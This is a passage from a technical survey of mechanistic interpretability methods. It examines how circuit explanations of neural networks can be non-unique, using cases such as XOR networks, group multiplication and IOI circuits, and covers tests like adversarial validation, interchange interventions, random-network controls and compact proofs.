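| (2, −1, 1, 1), which is not in the data | 1 | 0 |

The transcoder matches the network's state after each layer, as in Olah's comparison with sorting programs. It bypasses the safeguard because it can compute the second state from the original inputs instead of from the first state. Ordinary transcoders, one for each layer, also reproduced the outputs perfectly, but their second-layer feature read only e, f, g and h, as the network does.

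The training penalty favours the shortcut. When the answer is "true", the correct explanation needs at least one active feature at each of the two layers. The shortcut needs only one in total, because a feature that is already active can write to another layer with little or no increase in the penalty. Some versions of the penalty also depend on the size of what a feature writes, measured across all its outputs as a single vector. Writing with strength 1 to each of N layers then adds √N to the penalty, while using a separate feature for each layer would add N. For two layers, these penalties are about 1.41 and 2.

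The researchers suggest penalising each layer's output separately. A reader who tried this on the Qwen 3 family of language models reported that it made little difference to how active features were spread across layers.

### Evidence from language models

If the same thing happens in language models, cross-layer transcoders should rely disproportionately on features in early layers. In GPT-2 small, the first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later layers. Ordinary transcoders, which each predict the output of a single layer, showed no such imbalance when the researchers trained them together under otherwise matching conditions. In Gemma-2, nearly all the direct support for the model's chosen word came from the first two layers of the cross-layer transcoder, while all layers of the ordinary transcoders contributed comparable amounts.

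The two kinds of transcoder can also lead to different explanations of the same answer. A standard software licence contains the words "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or sell", and Gemma-2 predicts "sell" with near certainty. The ordinary transcoders suggest that the model combines features for words about selling with features for lists of present-tense verbs. The cross-layer transcoder has no counterpart to the verb features and suggests that the model memorised the text.

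Lange and colleagues found that the verb features also responded to 11 of 20 new texts with lists of such verbs and to none of 20 texts without them. Suppressing the features made the model predict "selling" instead. This is good evidence that the features can influence the model's choice of verb form, but it doesn't show how the model normally completes the licence. The researchers accept that the model may have memorised it, in which case the extra structure is an artefact of the ordinary transcoders. *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism*, by the interpretability company Goodfire, reports a similarly ambiguous result. Its account of how GPT-2 compares numbers, based on a cross-layer transcoder, differed in places from the one researchers had found earlier by patching. Goodfire took this as partly a success and partly a hint that such substitutes may divide up computations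 differently.

A commenter on the toy model said that unfaithfulness matters only if it leads to wrong predictions about the network on unfamiliar inputs, and asked for an example with inputs other than +1 and −1. Lange welcomed the test but thought faithfulness requires more. Two networks might multiply any two numbers correctly, one by repeated addition and the other by the method taught in school, so their outputs would match on every input. Hiding an intermediate result from the next step could still distinguish them, as it does in the third row of the table.

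## Incompatible hypotheses with equal scores

Hiding an intermediate result can separate two hypotheses only if someone has thought of both. A researcher usually has only one, and has little reason to look for another once it scores perfectly. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough for a computer to list the possible explanations, then counted how many passed the usual tests perfectly.

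The term "identifiable" comes from statistics, where a model is identifiable if only one setting of its parameters fits the data. Similarly, an explanation of a network is identifiable if no incompatible explanation passes the same tests. Two explanations are incompatible if they give different algorithms for the same behaviour, or if they place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. This definition applies only when both explanations serve the same purpose and simplify the network in the same way, because an account of a network's layers and an account of its neurons can both be true.

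### Explanations of a six-neuron network

One of the networks learned XOR with two hidden layers of three neurons each. Méloux and colleagues tried two approaches that researchers use to explain networks: finding a circuit first and then working out what its parts compute, or proposing an algorithm first and then looking for neurons that could hold its intermediate values.

They started from circuits and ran every possible circuit as a separate network, with everything outside it deleted. Of these, 85 got every answer right. They then tried to assign a logic gate to each neuron. A gate outputs 0 or 1, but a neuron's activation can be any number, so each assignment needs a dividing line between activations that count as 0 and those that count as 1. Suppose a neuron's activation is 2 when neither input is 1, 1 when one of them is, and 0 when both are. The neuron computes "not both" if the line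 is at 0.5 and "neither" if it is at 1.5. An interpretation of the circuit is valid if all its gates fit together and compute XOR. The 85 circuits averaged 535.8 valid interpretations each, or 45,543 in total.

The researchers took two algorithms for computing XOR and searched the network for groups of neurons that could hold each algorithm's intermediate values. To test a placement of a value in a group, they patched the group's activations and checked that the network's answer changed exactly as the algorithm's would. They found 159 placements that passed for every pair of inputs, including some for each algorithm.

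Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of interpretations from 38 to 910,000 and the median number of placements from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2 percent of the networks had exactly one placement, and none had exactly one interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced both numbers, but the effect levelled off after about four gates.

Nobody can list every circuit in a large network, but Méloux and colleagues found a minimum number of circuits for one such network. They trained it to tell handwritten zeros from ones, using two layers of 128 neurons followed by a narrow section. The narrow section had 3,209 circuits that reproduced its behaviour. Each of these, combined with the whole earlier section, forms a circuit for the full network, so the full network has at least 3,209.

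### How many of these explanations really disagree

The counts overstate the problem somewhat. If a perfect circuit stays perfect when an idle neuron is added, the two versions are counted separately. Some interpretations also differ only in ways that never matter.

Méloux and colleagues list all 24 interpretations of one circuit in another XOR network. The circuit has two neurons in each hidden layer. In half of the interpretations, the first neuron in the first layer signals "not both inputs are 1" and the second signals "neither input is 1". In the other half, the roles are swapped. Both versions fit because each neuron's activation has three levels, depending on how many inputs are 1.

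Within each half, many interpretations disagree only about combinations of signals that never occur. For example, "neither" can't be true while "not both" is false. So a later neuron that receives these two signals has the same value on every input whether it is an OR gate or a copy of "not both". If we merge the interpretations that give every neuron the same value on every input, the 24 become six.

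Some of the remaining disagreements are real, because they lead to predictions that cannot both be correct. Suppose we run the circuit on (0, 0) but copy in the first neuron's activation from (0, 1). If the neuron signals "not both", its signal is the same for both inputs, so the answer should stay 0. If it signals "neither", its signal changes, and the two neurons now send the signals they would send on (0, 1), so the answer should become 1.

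Both interpretations passed because the search that starts from circuits compares the gates only with activations that occur together on real inputs. The search that starts from algorithms swaps activations, and it found far fewer explanations of the same network. Four of the 56 formulas for XOR passed, with 12 placements between them, so at least half of the 24 interpretations fail when the test swaps activations in the full network. Two of the four formulas are the other two with true and false exchanged inside the network. All four put "both inputs are 1", or its opposite, in the same first-layer neuron.

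This is encouraging for causal tests, but the explanation still isn't unique, because several placements passed every swap. Méloux and colleagues found that choosing the smallest or simplest circuit didn't single out one explanation either. They also doubt that one extra node is a good enough reason to reject a completely different account.

### Two accounts of group multiplication

Researchers tend to discover rival explanations of larger networks when two teams study the same problem, as happened with networks trained on group multiplication. A group is a set with a rule for combining any two of its elements into a third. In the main example, S₅, the elements are the 120 permutations, or rearrangements, of five objects, and the product of two permutations is the result of applying one after the other. The network receives two permutations and is trained to output their product.

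The network has one hidden layer. Each neuron adds a number that depends on the left permutation to a number that depends on the right one. If the sum is positive, the neuron passes it on, raising or lowering the logits of the 120 possible answers.

*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) concluded that the network multiplies matrices as part of a three-step algorithm. Matrices can represent permutations so that multiplying two matrices corresponds to combining the permutations they represent.

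1. Convert the inputs a and b into matrices.
2. Multiply the matrices to get the matrix for ab.
3. For each possible answer c, multiply this by the matrix that undoes c, and use the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) as the logit.

With permutation matrices for S₅, the trace is the number of objects that stay in place. If c is correct, undoing it returns every object to its place, so the trace is 5. For any other c, the trace is at most 3. The network appeared to use a set of smaller matrices whose traces are all lower by 1, along with a signal for whether a permutation is odd or even.

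Their causal evidence looked strong. When they removed the part of the neurons' activity corresponding to the product matrix, the loss rose from 0.0000024 to 7.55, worse than random guessing. When they replaced the relevant neurons with the exact matrix entries, the loss fell 70 percent below its original value. A scrubbing-style score would therefore have been very slightly above 100 percent.

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) trained the same kind of network and found no evidence that it multiplies matrices, apart from the odd-or-even signal. They noticed that almost every neuron responds similarly to all the permutations within large sets called cosets, such as all permutations that move object 1 to place 5.

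A neuron can check whether a product belongs to that coset. The permutation that acts first moves object 1 to some place k. The other permutation moves whatever is in some place m to place 5. The product therefore moves object 1 to place 5 exactly when k equals m. The neuron can store −4, −2, 0, 2 or 4 for the five values of k, and 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4 for the five values of m, so that the two numbers cancel only when k and m match. If the neuron is active, the product isn't in the coset, and the network can rule out the answers that are. (A negative sum also leaves the neuron inactive, so other neurons with the signs reversed cover those cases.)

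When Stander and colleagues removed the neurons that didn't fit this pattern, accuracy stayed the same in 126 of 128 networks. They argued that the two algorithms can't be equivalent, partly because S₅ has 156 subgroups, each with its own cosets, but far fewer basic matrix representations.

Yet the two algorithms can give every answer the same logit. The trace for an answer counts the objects that the answer and the true product send to the same place. This is also the number of cosets of this type that contain both. For example, if the true product exchanges objects 1 and 2 and leaves the other three alone, the answer "nothing moves" scores 3 under both algorithms. Matching the network's outputs therefore couldn't decide between them.

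### What each test missed

Besides using outputs as evidence, Stander and colleagues changed the network in several ways that their account predicted would help or hurt. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024), Wu, Jaburi and colleagues repeated these interventions on networks that add numbers modulo 53. Because 53 is prime, this group has only trivial subgroups, so a network can't solve the task with cosets.

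| Intervention | Accuracy on S₅ | Accuracy on addition modulo 53 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Exchange the left and right inputs' embeddings | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse the sign of both sets of numbers | 100% | 99.69% |
| Reverse the sign of one set | 0% | 0% |
| Pass on the absolute value of each sum | 100% | 99.88% |
| Add noise with an average of +1 | 88% | 49.80% |
| Add noise with an average of −1 | 98% | 83.17% |

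Both columns show the same pattern. For example, replacing each neuron's output with the absolute value of its sum lowered the loss because it roughly doubled the signal, which makes a network that is already right more confident. The signal doubles because a neuron's usual output is half its sum plus half the absolute value of its sum, and in these networks the first part adds up to zero over all the neurons. Stander and colleagues had found the lower loss strange and thought the matrix account did not predict it. But the effect does not depend on which algorithm the network uses, so passing these interventions gave the coset account little support against other accounts.

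The evidence from Chughtai and colleagues had a different gap. They showed that the product matrix could be read from the neurons' activity and that removing this information ruined performance, but they did not work out how the neurons produced it. Their results show that the network has information about the product, but not that it got this information by multiplying the input matrices.

The coset account left out details that decide whether the algorithm works. Many choices of stored numbers cancel in the right places, but some of them would also nearly cancel in the wrong ones. The account also places few constraints on how the neurons affect the answers and does not explain why each neuron uses only one matrix representation.

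Wu and colleagues found a structure that accounts for both sets of observations. In the simplest case it consists of five evenly spaced vectors of length 1 in four-dimensional space. The matrix for a permutation, ρ, moves these vectors among themselves in the same way as the permutation moves the five objects. The circuit has a neuron for each of the 25 ordered pairs of vectors, b and b′. If x and y are the inputs, and x⁻¹ means undoing x, then apart from a scaling factor the logit for an answer z is

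f(z) = −Σ [ b · ρ(x⁻¹zy⁻¹) b′ ] × ReLU( a · (b − b′) )

where the sum covers all the pairs and a is a fixed vector. If z is correct, x⁻¹zy⁻¹ moves nothing, and the first bracket is just b · b′. This is 1 if the vectors are the same and −¼ if they differ. But when they are the same, the ReLU term is zero. The pairs that would count against the correct answer therefore drop out. For a wrong answer, the matrix turns some b′ into a different vector b, and pairs with a positive ReLU term then lower the logit.

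The stored numbers in such a neuron are constant on cosets and draw on a single representation. Wu and colleagues prove that, conversely, any set of stored numbers with both properties has this form. Both earlier teams had described individual neurons correctly, but their explanations of how the neurons work together were wrong or incomplete.

The new account also explains why the networks learn one four-dimensional representation much more often than another of the same dimension, which had puzzled Chughtai and colleagues. The smallest suitable set of vectors has five members for the more common representation and ten for the other, so their circuits need 25 and 100 neurons respectively.

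Even so, when Wu and colleagues tried to turn the new account into proofs of accuracy, they found that it fits only about half of the 100 networks they had trained on S₅. In some of the others, *a* varies between neurons or some pairs of vectors are missing. All of the networks have the two properties that the earlier teams described, so those properties don't determine the algorithm.

### Alternative circuits in language models

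There is little doubt that alternative circuits exist in language models. Yavuz (2026) reports in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* that Chen and colleagues found structurally different circuits for the same task in large language models, all of them small and faithful. Researchers disagree about how to interpret such circuits.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* concludes that the alternative circuits it found were different samples of one mechanism. The paper studies five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, on a copying task. If a text contains A B C D and later A B C, the model should predict D. The paper uses the same search method on words of different frequencies to extract 75 circuits. The circuits contained different edges, and the ones for rare words were larger.

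Despite these differences, the circuits were largely interchangeable. Edges found only in the circuit for one frequency range also helped with words from the other ranges. In all but the smallest model, the edges common to most frequency ranges recovered at least 99 percent of the circuits' performance on their own. When the researchers copied internal activations between runs with rare and common words, the copied activations worked equally well.

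To check that their tests could detect a real difference, the researchers trained small transformers to follow two rules. One cue meant the model should copy from the prompt, and the other meant it should ignore the prompt and recall a memorised pair. The tests distinguished the circuits for the two rules, but they could still have missed very small differences, differences at particular word positions, or differences between features within one component.

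The circuits' scores also depended on which connections the researchers kept. Keeping every outgoing connection from each component in a circuit, as many studies do, raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the connections the search had selected. The extra connections made poor circuits look good and hid differences in what the selected connections could do.

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, reached a different conclusion about GPT-2 small and IOI. Mahale asked whether two analysts who made different but defensible choices would give a regulator the same explanation, and combined published options for searching, ablating and scoring in 15,840 ways. Of these combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit. The median pair of circuits shared only 4 percent of the edges found in either one.

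Mahale then compared which sentences the circuits got right. Two circuits agreed 60.3 percent of the time on average, where agreement means that both were right or both were wrong. But circuits with the same accuracies would agree about 59.7 percent of the time even if their mistakes were unrelated. Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance:

kappa = (0.603 − 0.597) / (1 − 0.597) = 0.015

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Mahale takes this result as an answer to the Pythia study, because interchangeable circuits should succeed and fail on the same sentences.

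The result shows that the circuits aren't interchangeable, but many of them weren't good explanations. A third had only 10 edges, and circuits of that size were right about 51 percent of the time, close to what guessing between the two names would give. We would expect a kappa near zero for two circuits that are mostly guessing.

Kappa was also low for the largest circuits, which were right about 95 percent of the time. This result is harder to dismiss, but at that accuracy kappa depends mainly on whether the circuits make the same rare mistakes. Two circuits that are each right 95 percent of the time, with unrelated mistakes, agree on 0.95² + 0.05², or 90.5 percent of sentences, and have a kappa of zero. They could still share a mechanism and make different mistakes because their ablations disturb it differently. Conversely, two circuits with quite different mechanisms agree on every sentence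 if both are always right.

Mahale also found that 48 percent of the circuits located the behaviour mainly in early layers and 44 percent mainly in late ones. These claims could both be true, although Mahale regards them as contradictory. The first came mostly from large circuits and the second mostly from small ones. The published IOI circuit has both early heads, which detect the repeated name, and late heads, which copy the answer, so a small circuit might contain only the end of this process. Mahale's stronger evidence is that pairs of circuits of the same size still pointed to different parts of the model 27 percent of the time, compared with 38 percent for random circuits.

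### Neurons that can replace each other

Yavuz studied groups of neurons small enough to test every subset. One question was "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" To answer "Scar", a model has to identify the main character as Simba. Yavuz selected 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from a run on "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" This often made the model prefer "Simba".

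Yavuz repeated this for questions of the same kind in three models with one to two billion parameters, and tested all 4,096 subsets of each group. The full group changed the model's preference on 28 questions, counting each model separately. On 17 of these, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the preference alone (3 of 10 questions in Qwen3-1.7B, 7 of 10 in Llama-3.2-1B and 7 of 8 in Gemma-3-1B).

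Separate subsets like these can exist without rival mechanisms. Suppose each of four neurons can reduce the right answer's lead by 0.6 logits, and their effects add up. If the lead is 1, any two neurons are enough to erase it, so the four can be split into two separate pairs that both work. If the lead is 1.5, three neurons are necessary, and any two sets of three must overlap. The neurons do the same thing in both cases. The measured effects were close to additive, and separate subsets existed on 13 of 15 questions with a lead below 4 logits, but on only 4 of 13 with a larger lead. Yavuz chose the cut-off after seeing some of the results, so the exact split is only suggestive.

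The three studies use different definitions of an alternative and different tests of whether alternatives are equivalent.

| Study | Alternatives | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* | Circuits from one search method, using words of different frequencies | Do edges and activations from one condition work in another? | Yes, as far as the test could tell |
| Mahale | Circuits of many sizes, from many combinations of methods | Are the circuits right on the same sentences? | Hardly more often than chance |
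| Yavuz | Separate subsets of 12 chosen neurons | Can patching each subset change the preferred answer? | Yes, on 17 of 28 questions |

All three results could be true of the same model. It might have one mechanism with several interchangeable connections, while poor circuits capture different fragments of it and several small groups of neurons can each change a close decision. Only the Pythia study tested whether the circuits' internal activations could replace each other, so it provides the best evidence about mechanisms. But it covers simple tasks, and Mahale's result is a good reason not to assume that every pair of circuits found by a search is equivalent.

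### When two explanations can both be true

A defender of these methods could reply that a network may have more than one correct explanation. That reply works only if the explanations don't contradict each other.

In a small version of Wang and colleagues' model with two identical subcircuits, two components, L and R, both hold an input x, which is 0 or 1 with equal chance. The output is the larger of the two values. One hypothesis is that L produces the output, and the other is that R does. If we test each by setting the other component to zero, both score 100 percent. Both are true if they mean only that the named component is sufficient, but false if they also mean that the other is irrelevant. Resampling the other component reveals that it matters, because the output is wrong whenever x is 0 and the resampled value is 1. That happens a quarter of the time, so each hypothesis recovers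 only 50 percent of the loss.

Explanations can also be compatible because they describe different levels of detail. In the XOR circuit, a neuron with three levels of activation carries information about "not both" and about "neither". Both are covered by the more detailed description that its activation depends on how many inputs are 1. The coset and matrix descriptions of a neuron in the S₅ network are compatible in a similar way. But claims about how the rest of the network uses the neuron can still conflict. The two interpretations of the XOR neuron predict different answers after the same swap, so they can't both be right, though both could be wrong if later neurons respond to all three levels.

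Méloux and colleagues compare the situation to physics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics describe the world in different terms but predict the same experimental results. If two explanations of a network predict the same result for every intervention, it is hard to see what further fact would make only one of them true. Agreeing on every intervention is a much stricter condition than having equal scores, or even being extensionally equivalent, because researchers can set any activation in a network to any value. This gives them many more ways to find a disagreement than the few swaps behind a typical score.

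Méloux and colleagues also consider the more practical view that an explanation only has to be useful for prediction or control. On that view, equal scores may be enough for someone who wants to predict the network's answers on similar inputs, but not for someone who plans to edit the network, because rival explanations can imply different edits.

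## Tests that can reject a high-scoring hypothesis

To choose between explanations with equal scores, a researcher needs an experiment for which the explanations predict different results. No known experiment can rule out every false explanation. Redwood Research suspects that no efficient procedure could, because the problem is probably NP-hard, meaning that the work would become unmanageable as networks get larger. Researchers have proposed several partial tests, each of which misses some mistakes that others catch.

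### Adversarial validation

One proposal is to let an opponent add details to the hypothesis. If an addition changes the score considerably, the hypothesis left out something important. Redwood credits this idea largely to the Alignment Research Center (ARC).

The join of the two hypotheses combines the original with the opponent's addition, and it permits a swap only if both hypotheses permit it. Equivalently, each node of the joined interpretation holds a pair of values, one from each hypothesis, and two inputs match at that node only if both values match.

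In the hash-guessing game, the false hypothesis was that the network outputs its guess in EASY mode and the correct bit in HARD mode. The network earned an average of 2.625 points when scrubbed under this hypothesis, compared with 0.25 when intact. Suppose an opponent adds to the hypothesis that the mode matters too. Scrubbing can now replace a HARD input only with another HARD input, on which the network outputs "I don't know" and earns nothing. EASY inputs still get replacements with the same guess, so they earn 0.5. The average reward falls to 0.25 and the recovery from 273 percent to 100 percent.

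The drop reveals the omission, but the joined hypothesis still wrongly includes the claim that the network computes hashes in HARD mode, and it now scores exactly 100 percent. No further addition can change that score, because none of the remaining swaps changes the network's output. Joins only ever remove swaps, so an opponent can expose what a hypothesis leaves out but not what it wrongly includes. An opponent can therefore never expose the hypothesis that everything matters. Redwood has considered limiting how much randomness each hypothesis can remove from the test, but has not worked out the details.

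The method is better than the completeness test at detecting omissions. In the three-head network, the circuit with only the +3 head passes the completeness test and scores 100 percent, but an opponent who adds just the −1 head lowers the score to 67 percent. The opponent can also require scrubbing to draw two activations from the same input. In the example where two halves of the same interference came from separate inputs, this raises the loss from 4 to 6 and reveals the missing component u. Redwood leans towards separate draws as the default partly because either side can then ask for two terms to come from the same input.

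The main unsolved problem is that the opponent may want to rewrite the network's graph differently from the researcher, and Redwood has no general way to join hypotheses whose graphs don't fit together. For example, one side might write a sum as (a + b) + (c + d) and the other as (a + c) + (b + d). The graphs then have different nodes, such as a + b in the first and a + c in the second, and neither has a place for the other's. Redwood considers this a serious gap because rewriting seems so important in practice, and ARC had worked on essentially the same problem for some time without solving it.

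### The worst permitted swap

Causal scrubbing makes all the permitted swaps at random, but if a hypothesis is true, any selection of them should be harmless. In the discussion of *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, Shlegeris therefore suggested choosing the selection that makes the hypothesis look worst. He considered this equivalent to letting an opponent choose a join. One of the study's researchers expected it to solve the cancellation problem, because good results can't offset bad ones when only the worst result counts.

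Another commenter pointed out that some selections don't correspond to any join. If a hypothesis treats several activations as interchangeable, the experimenter could replace all of them with the same one, but a join can only divide the activations into smaller groups and draw at random within each group.

The two cancellation examples show that this difference matters. In one, a program's sums are always 2 too high, and the hypothesis leaves out the last number, which is +1 or −1. In the other, the label is the XOR of two bits, the program returns the first bit, and the hypothesis is that it returns the second.

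| Swaps | Loss in the sum example | Loss in the XOR example |
|---|---|---|
| None (intact program) | 2 | 0.5 |
| All permitted swaps, at random | 2 | 0.5 |
| The worst join | 2 | 0.75 |
| The worst single replacement for each interchangeable group | 3 | 0.5 |
| The worst replacement for each input | 3 | 1 |

No join can expose the wrong hypothesis in the sum example. No matter how the opponent groups the inputs, scrubbing replaces +1 with −1 as often as it replaces −1 with +1, and the resulting errors of 0 and 4 still average 2. Replacing the last number in every input with +1 does expose the hypothesis, because half the errors stay at 2 and the other half rise to 4.

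In the XOR example, the reverse is true. An opponent can add the claim that the first bit matters whenever the second bit is 1. The program is always wrong on those inputs, and with this addition, scrubbing no longer corrects half of them by chance. Using one replacement for each group doesn't help the opponent, because the program then gives the same answer throughout each group and is right half the time.

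Choosing the worst replacement separately for each input catches both mistakes, but it is too harsh for most real networks. For example, although the component that identifies a sentence's subject is less reliable in long sentences than in short ones, the hypothesis that it represents the true subject is nearly right. If the component makes at least one mistake for each subject, the experimenter can always use that mistaken activation. The component is then wrong on every input, and the loss is 3, the same as if the hypothesis had called the component irrelevant. The researcher who welcomed the worst-case test also expected it to give less information about how wrong a hypothesis is. Comparing losses one input at a time exposes both cancellation examples without this drawback.

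### Predicting how the output should change

Every test so far checks whether the network's performance stays the same when the hypothesis implies it should. An interchange intervention also tests whether the output changes when it should. The experimenter runs the network on a base input but sets some activations to the values they have on a source input, then makes the corresponding change in the proposed algorithm and compares the network's output with the algorithm's.

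*Causal Abstraction* illustrates this with a task called hierarchical equality. The input is two pairs of shapes, and the answer is "true" if the shapes match in both pairs or in neither. The proposed algorithm first checks whether each pair matches, then whether the two results are the same.

1. Take the base input (pentagon, pentagon, triangle, square). The first pair matches and the second doesn't, so the answer is "false".
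2. Take the source input (square, pentagon, triangle, triangle), in which the second pair does match.
3. In the algorithm, replace the result for the second pair with its value on the source input. Both results are now "true", so the answer should change to "true".
4. In the network, copy over the activations that supposedly hold the result for the second pair, and see whether its answer changes to "true" as well.

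Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such experiments in which the network and the algorithm give the same answer. With three shapes, there are 81 inputs, 6,561 combinations of a base and one source, and 531,441 combinations of a base and two sources, with one source for each pair. A computer can check all of these, but in larger networks researchers have to test a sample.

Interchange intervention accuracy catches some errors that causal scrubbing can't. For instance, the hypothesis that the faulty program adds correctly recovers 100 percent of the loss under scrubbing, but its interchange intervention accuracy is zero because the program's answers never equal the correct sums.

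Interchange interventions can also expose redundant parts. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) analyses a network like the one with two copying components, L and R. Under zero ablation, either component scores perfectly alone. A preference for small circuits can't decide between them because they are the same size, and neither can any other preference that treats them alike. Suppose the input is 0 and the experimenter sets L to 1. The network outputs the larger of the two components' values, 1, while the hypothesis that only R matters predicts 0. Only the circuit with both components predicts the result of every such intervention. The paper also proves that adding experiments can never increase the number of explanations that fit perfectly.

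One gap is that the comparison covers only final outputs, so an algorithm can include imaginary steps as long as they never affect its answer. Another is that the result depends on the choice of interventions, and the researcher may not know in advance which ones would distinguish two explanations. *Causal Abstraction* leaves this choice open, along with how to compare outputs and whether to report an average or a maximum. It suggests that, for safety reasons, researchers might require a perfect match on some kinds of input and tolerate errors on others.

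A commenter asked Redwood Research whether it could add interventions that should change the network's behaviour. One of its researchers thought this might be a good idea but warned that such an intervention can put the network into a state that no real input produces. The network might then fail the test even if the hypothesis correctly describes how it works on real inputs.

### What an unrestricted mapping can do

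To copy "the result for the second pair" from one run to another, the experimenter must know where the network stores it. A network built by hand may store it in particular neurons, but a trained network is more likely to spread it over many, so researchers train a function called an alignment map to find it. The map converts a layer's activations into a new set of variables. The experimenter copies the values of some of these variables from one run to the other, then reverses the conversion. In distributed alignment search, the map is a rotation, so each new variable corresponds to a direction in the layer's activation space.

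Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under a few further assumptions, every algorithm for a task fits every network that solves it if the map can be any reversible function. The most important assumptions are that each layer keeps enough information to identify the input, and that for every possible answer, some setting of the layer makes the network give it.

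The rough reason is that the layer identifies the input, so a complicated enough map can compute everything the algorithm would compute from that input and store each result in its own variable. After a swap, the map has to convert the variables back into activations, and it can always choose activations that make the rest of the network give the answer the algorithm now requires. The map therefore carries out the whole algorithm, and the network only has to preserve the input and be able to produce each answer.

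The theorem shows only that such a map exists, so the researchers also tried to train one. They used reversible neural networks of various sizes as maps and measured accuracy on examples not used in training. On the hierarchical equality task, the most powerful map reached more than 80 percent accuracy in a network with random weights.

They then tested Pythia language models on IOI sentences. The proposed algorithm has one intermediate value, which records whether the giver is the first or second person named. With a powerful map, the algorithm perfectly fitted untrained models of every size. Although the models with 31 million and 70 million parameters never learn the task, the algorithm also fitted them after training, but less well.

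Rotations gave a more believable result than an eight-layer map. In the model with 410 million parameters, the rotations' accuracy rose during training along with the model's own performance and came close to perfect only at the end. The eight-layer map was nearly perfect throughout, including during the thousands of training steps before the model could do the task.

Using only rotations and other linear maps may not be enough, because there is growing evidence that some networks store some information in other ways. *Causal Abstraction* therefore argues against building linearity into the theory and proposes treating each choice of map as a hypothesis to test. Sutter and colleagues reply, in effect, that the usual test can't test that choice, because a more complicated map will nearly always score better. They know of no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow. They point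 out that researchers never settled the same argument about probes, which are small models trained to read a property from a network's activations.

I think the result is less damaging than "any algorithm fits any network" suggests, because researchers can restrict the map. But it does mean that high interchange accuracy is weak evidence for a hypothesis unless they also report how powerful the map was and how well the same kind of map does on a network that can't perform the task.

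### Controls on random networks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it tested many regions without correcting for chance. The paper proposes a similar check for research on neural networks. The researcher applies the whole method, including any search or training, to copies of the network with random weights. If B is the number of copies, the p-value is

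p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as high as the trained network) / (B + 1)

With 100 copies, four of which do at least as well as the trained network, p is 5/101, or just under 0.05. Twenty copies are enough to get p below 0.05 if none does as well as the trained network.

The paper tries this on probes. In the language model BERT, probes for whether a film review was positive did far better than guessing at every layer, but their results did not differ significantly from those at the same layer in 100 randomised copies of the model. Probes for parts of speech differed significantly only in the middle layers. Probes on a random network can do well because the words carry much of the information, and some of it survives a pass through random layers. The probes on BERT therefore detected real information, but in most layers there was no good evidence that it came from training.

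The result depends on what the experimenter randomises. In a test of whether a Pythia model represents the locations of places, the paper kept the model's trained word representations and randomised only the layers after them. The word representations alone explained about 45 percent of the variation in latitude and longitude. This fell to about 38 percent by the last random layer, and the trained layers did significantly better than that. This comparison shows what the later layers contribute, which a comparison with a fully random network would not.

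For the maps that fitted untrained Pythia models perfectly, this control would remove any reason to think the fit reflected something learned. It would also help with circuits found by search, since a search that finds equally good circuits in random networks gives little evidence about the trained one. Loss recovered isn't a suitable score here, because a random network's loss barely changes when the experimenter shuffles the labels, so the formula divides by a number close to zero. A measure of how closely the circuit matches its own network's outputs would avoid that problem.

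The paper calls this test a low bar. The test catches methods that would find an explanation in any network, but not a false explanation that depends on something the network learned. For example, the hypothesis that two heads in the parenthesis checker only compare the number of opening and closing parentheses should easily score higher on the trained network than on any random network, even though the heads also check the first symbol.

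### Turning an explanation into a proof

A much stricter approach is to use the explanation to prove that the network is accurate. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) describes such a proof as a "pessimal ablation", because the researcher must assume that the unexplained parts of the network take whatever values would do the most harm. If the network would still be right on 90 percent of inputs under that assumption, its real accuracy must be at least 90 percent.

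A guaranteed lower bound on the network's accuracy rules out the false positives caused by lucky ablations and cancelling errors. A wrong explanation can make the bound weak, but the bound can never exceed the network's true accuracy.

Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers, each with a single attention head, to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. In their explanation, the head pays more attention to larger numbers, giving each number about 3.4 times as much as the number just below it, and then copies what it attends to into the output. The positions of the numbers hardly matter. When the researchers zeroed the part of the attention calculation that depends on position, average accuracy went from 99.92 to 99.93 percent.

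They then wrote proofs that relied on this explanation to different degrees.

| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Approximate number of operations |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model on every input | 99.92% | 140 trillion |
| Treat the parts of the model separately and ignore the order of the numbers | 95.31% | 34 million |
| Use more of the explanation to avoid checking every combination of three numbers | 70.2% | 2 million |
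| As above, but also simplify the attention scores and the path that bypasses the head | 61.0% | 2 million |

The proof in the first row needs no explanation of the network, because the computer tries all of the roughly 17 million possible inputs. A language model has too many possible inputs for this, which is why the researchers want shorter proofs.

The proof in the second row only needs to check sequences with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. It ignores the order of the numbers, so it has to count any resulting error against the model. This cut the computation by a factor of about four million and lowered the guarantee by less than five percentage points. The next cut in computation, by a factor of about 16, lowered the guarantee by another 25 points.

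Gross and colleagues attribute much of this loss to small errors that have no structure they could describe. Suppose 100 parts of a network each add an error of +1 or −1 at random. The total is typically around 10 in either direction, because most of the errors cancel. But without an argument that they cancel, a proof must allow for a total of 100. If the right answer leads by 50 before the errors are added, the network will almost never make a mistake, but the proof can't guarantee a single correct answer. With a cruder treatment of the leftover errors, some of the proofs guaranteed an accuracy of only 0.0003 percent, far worse than guessing among 64 numbers.

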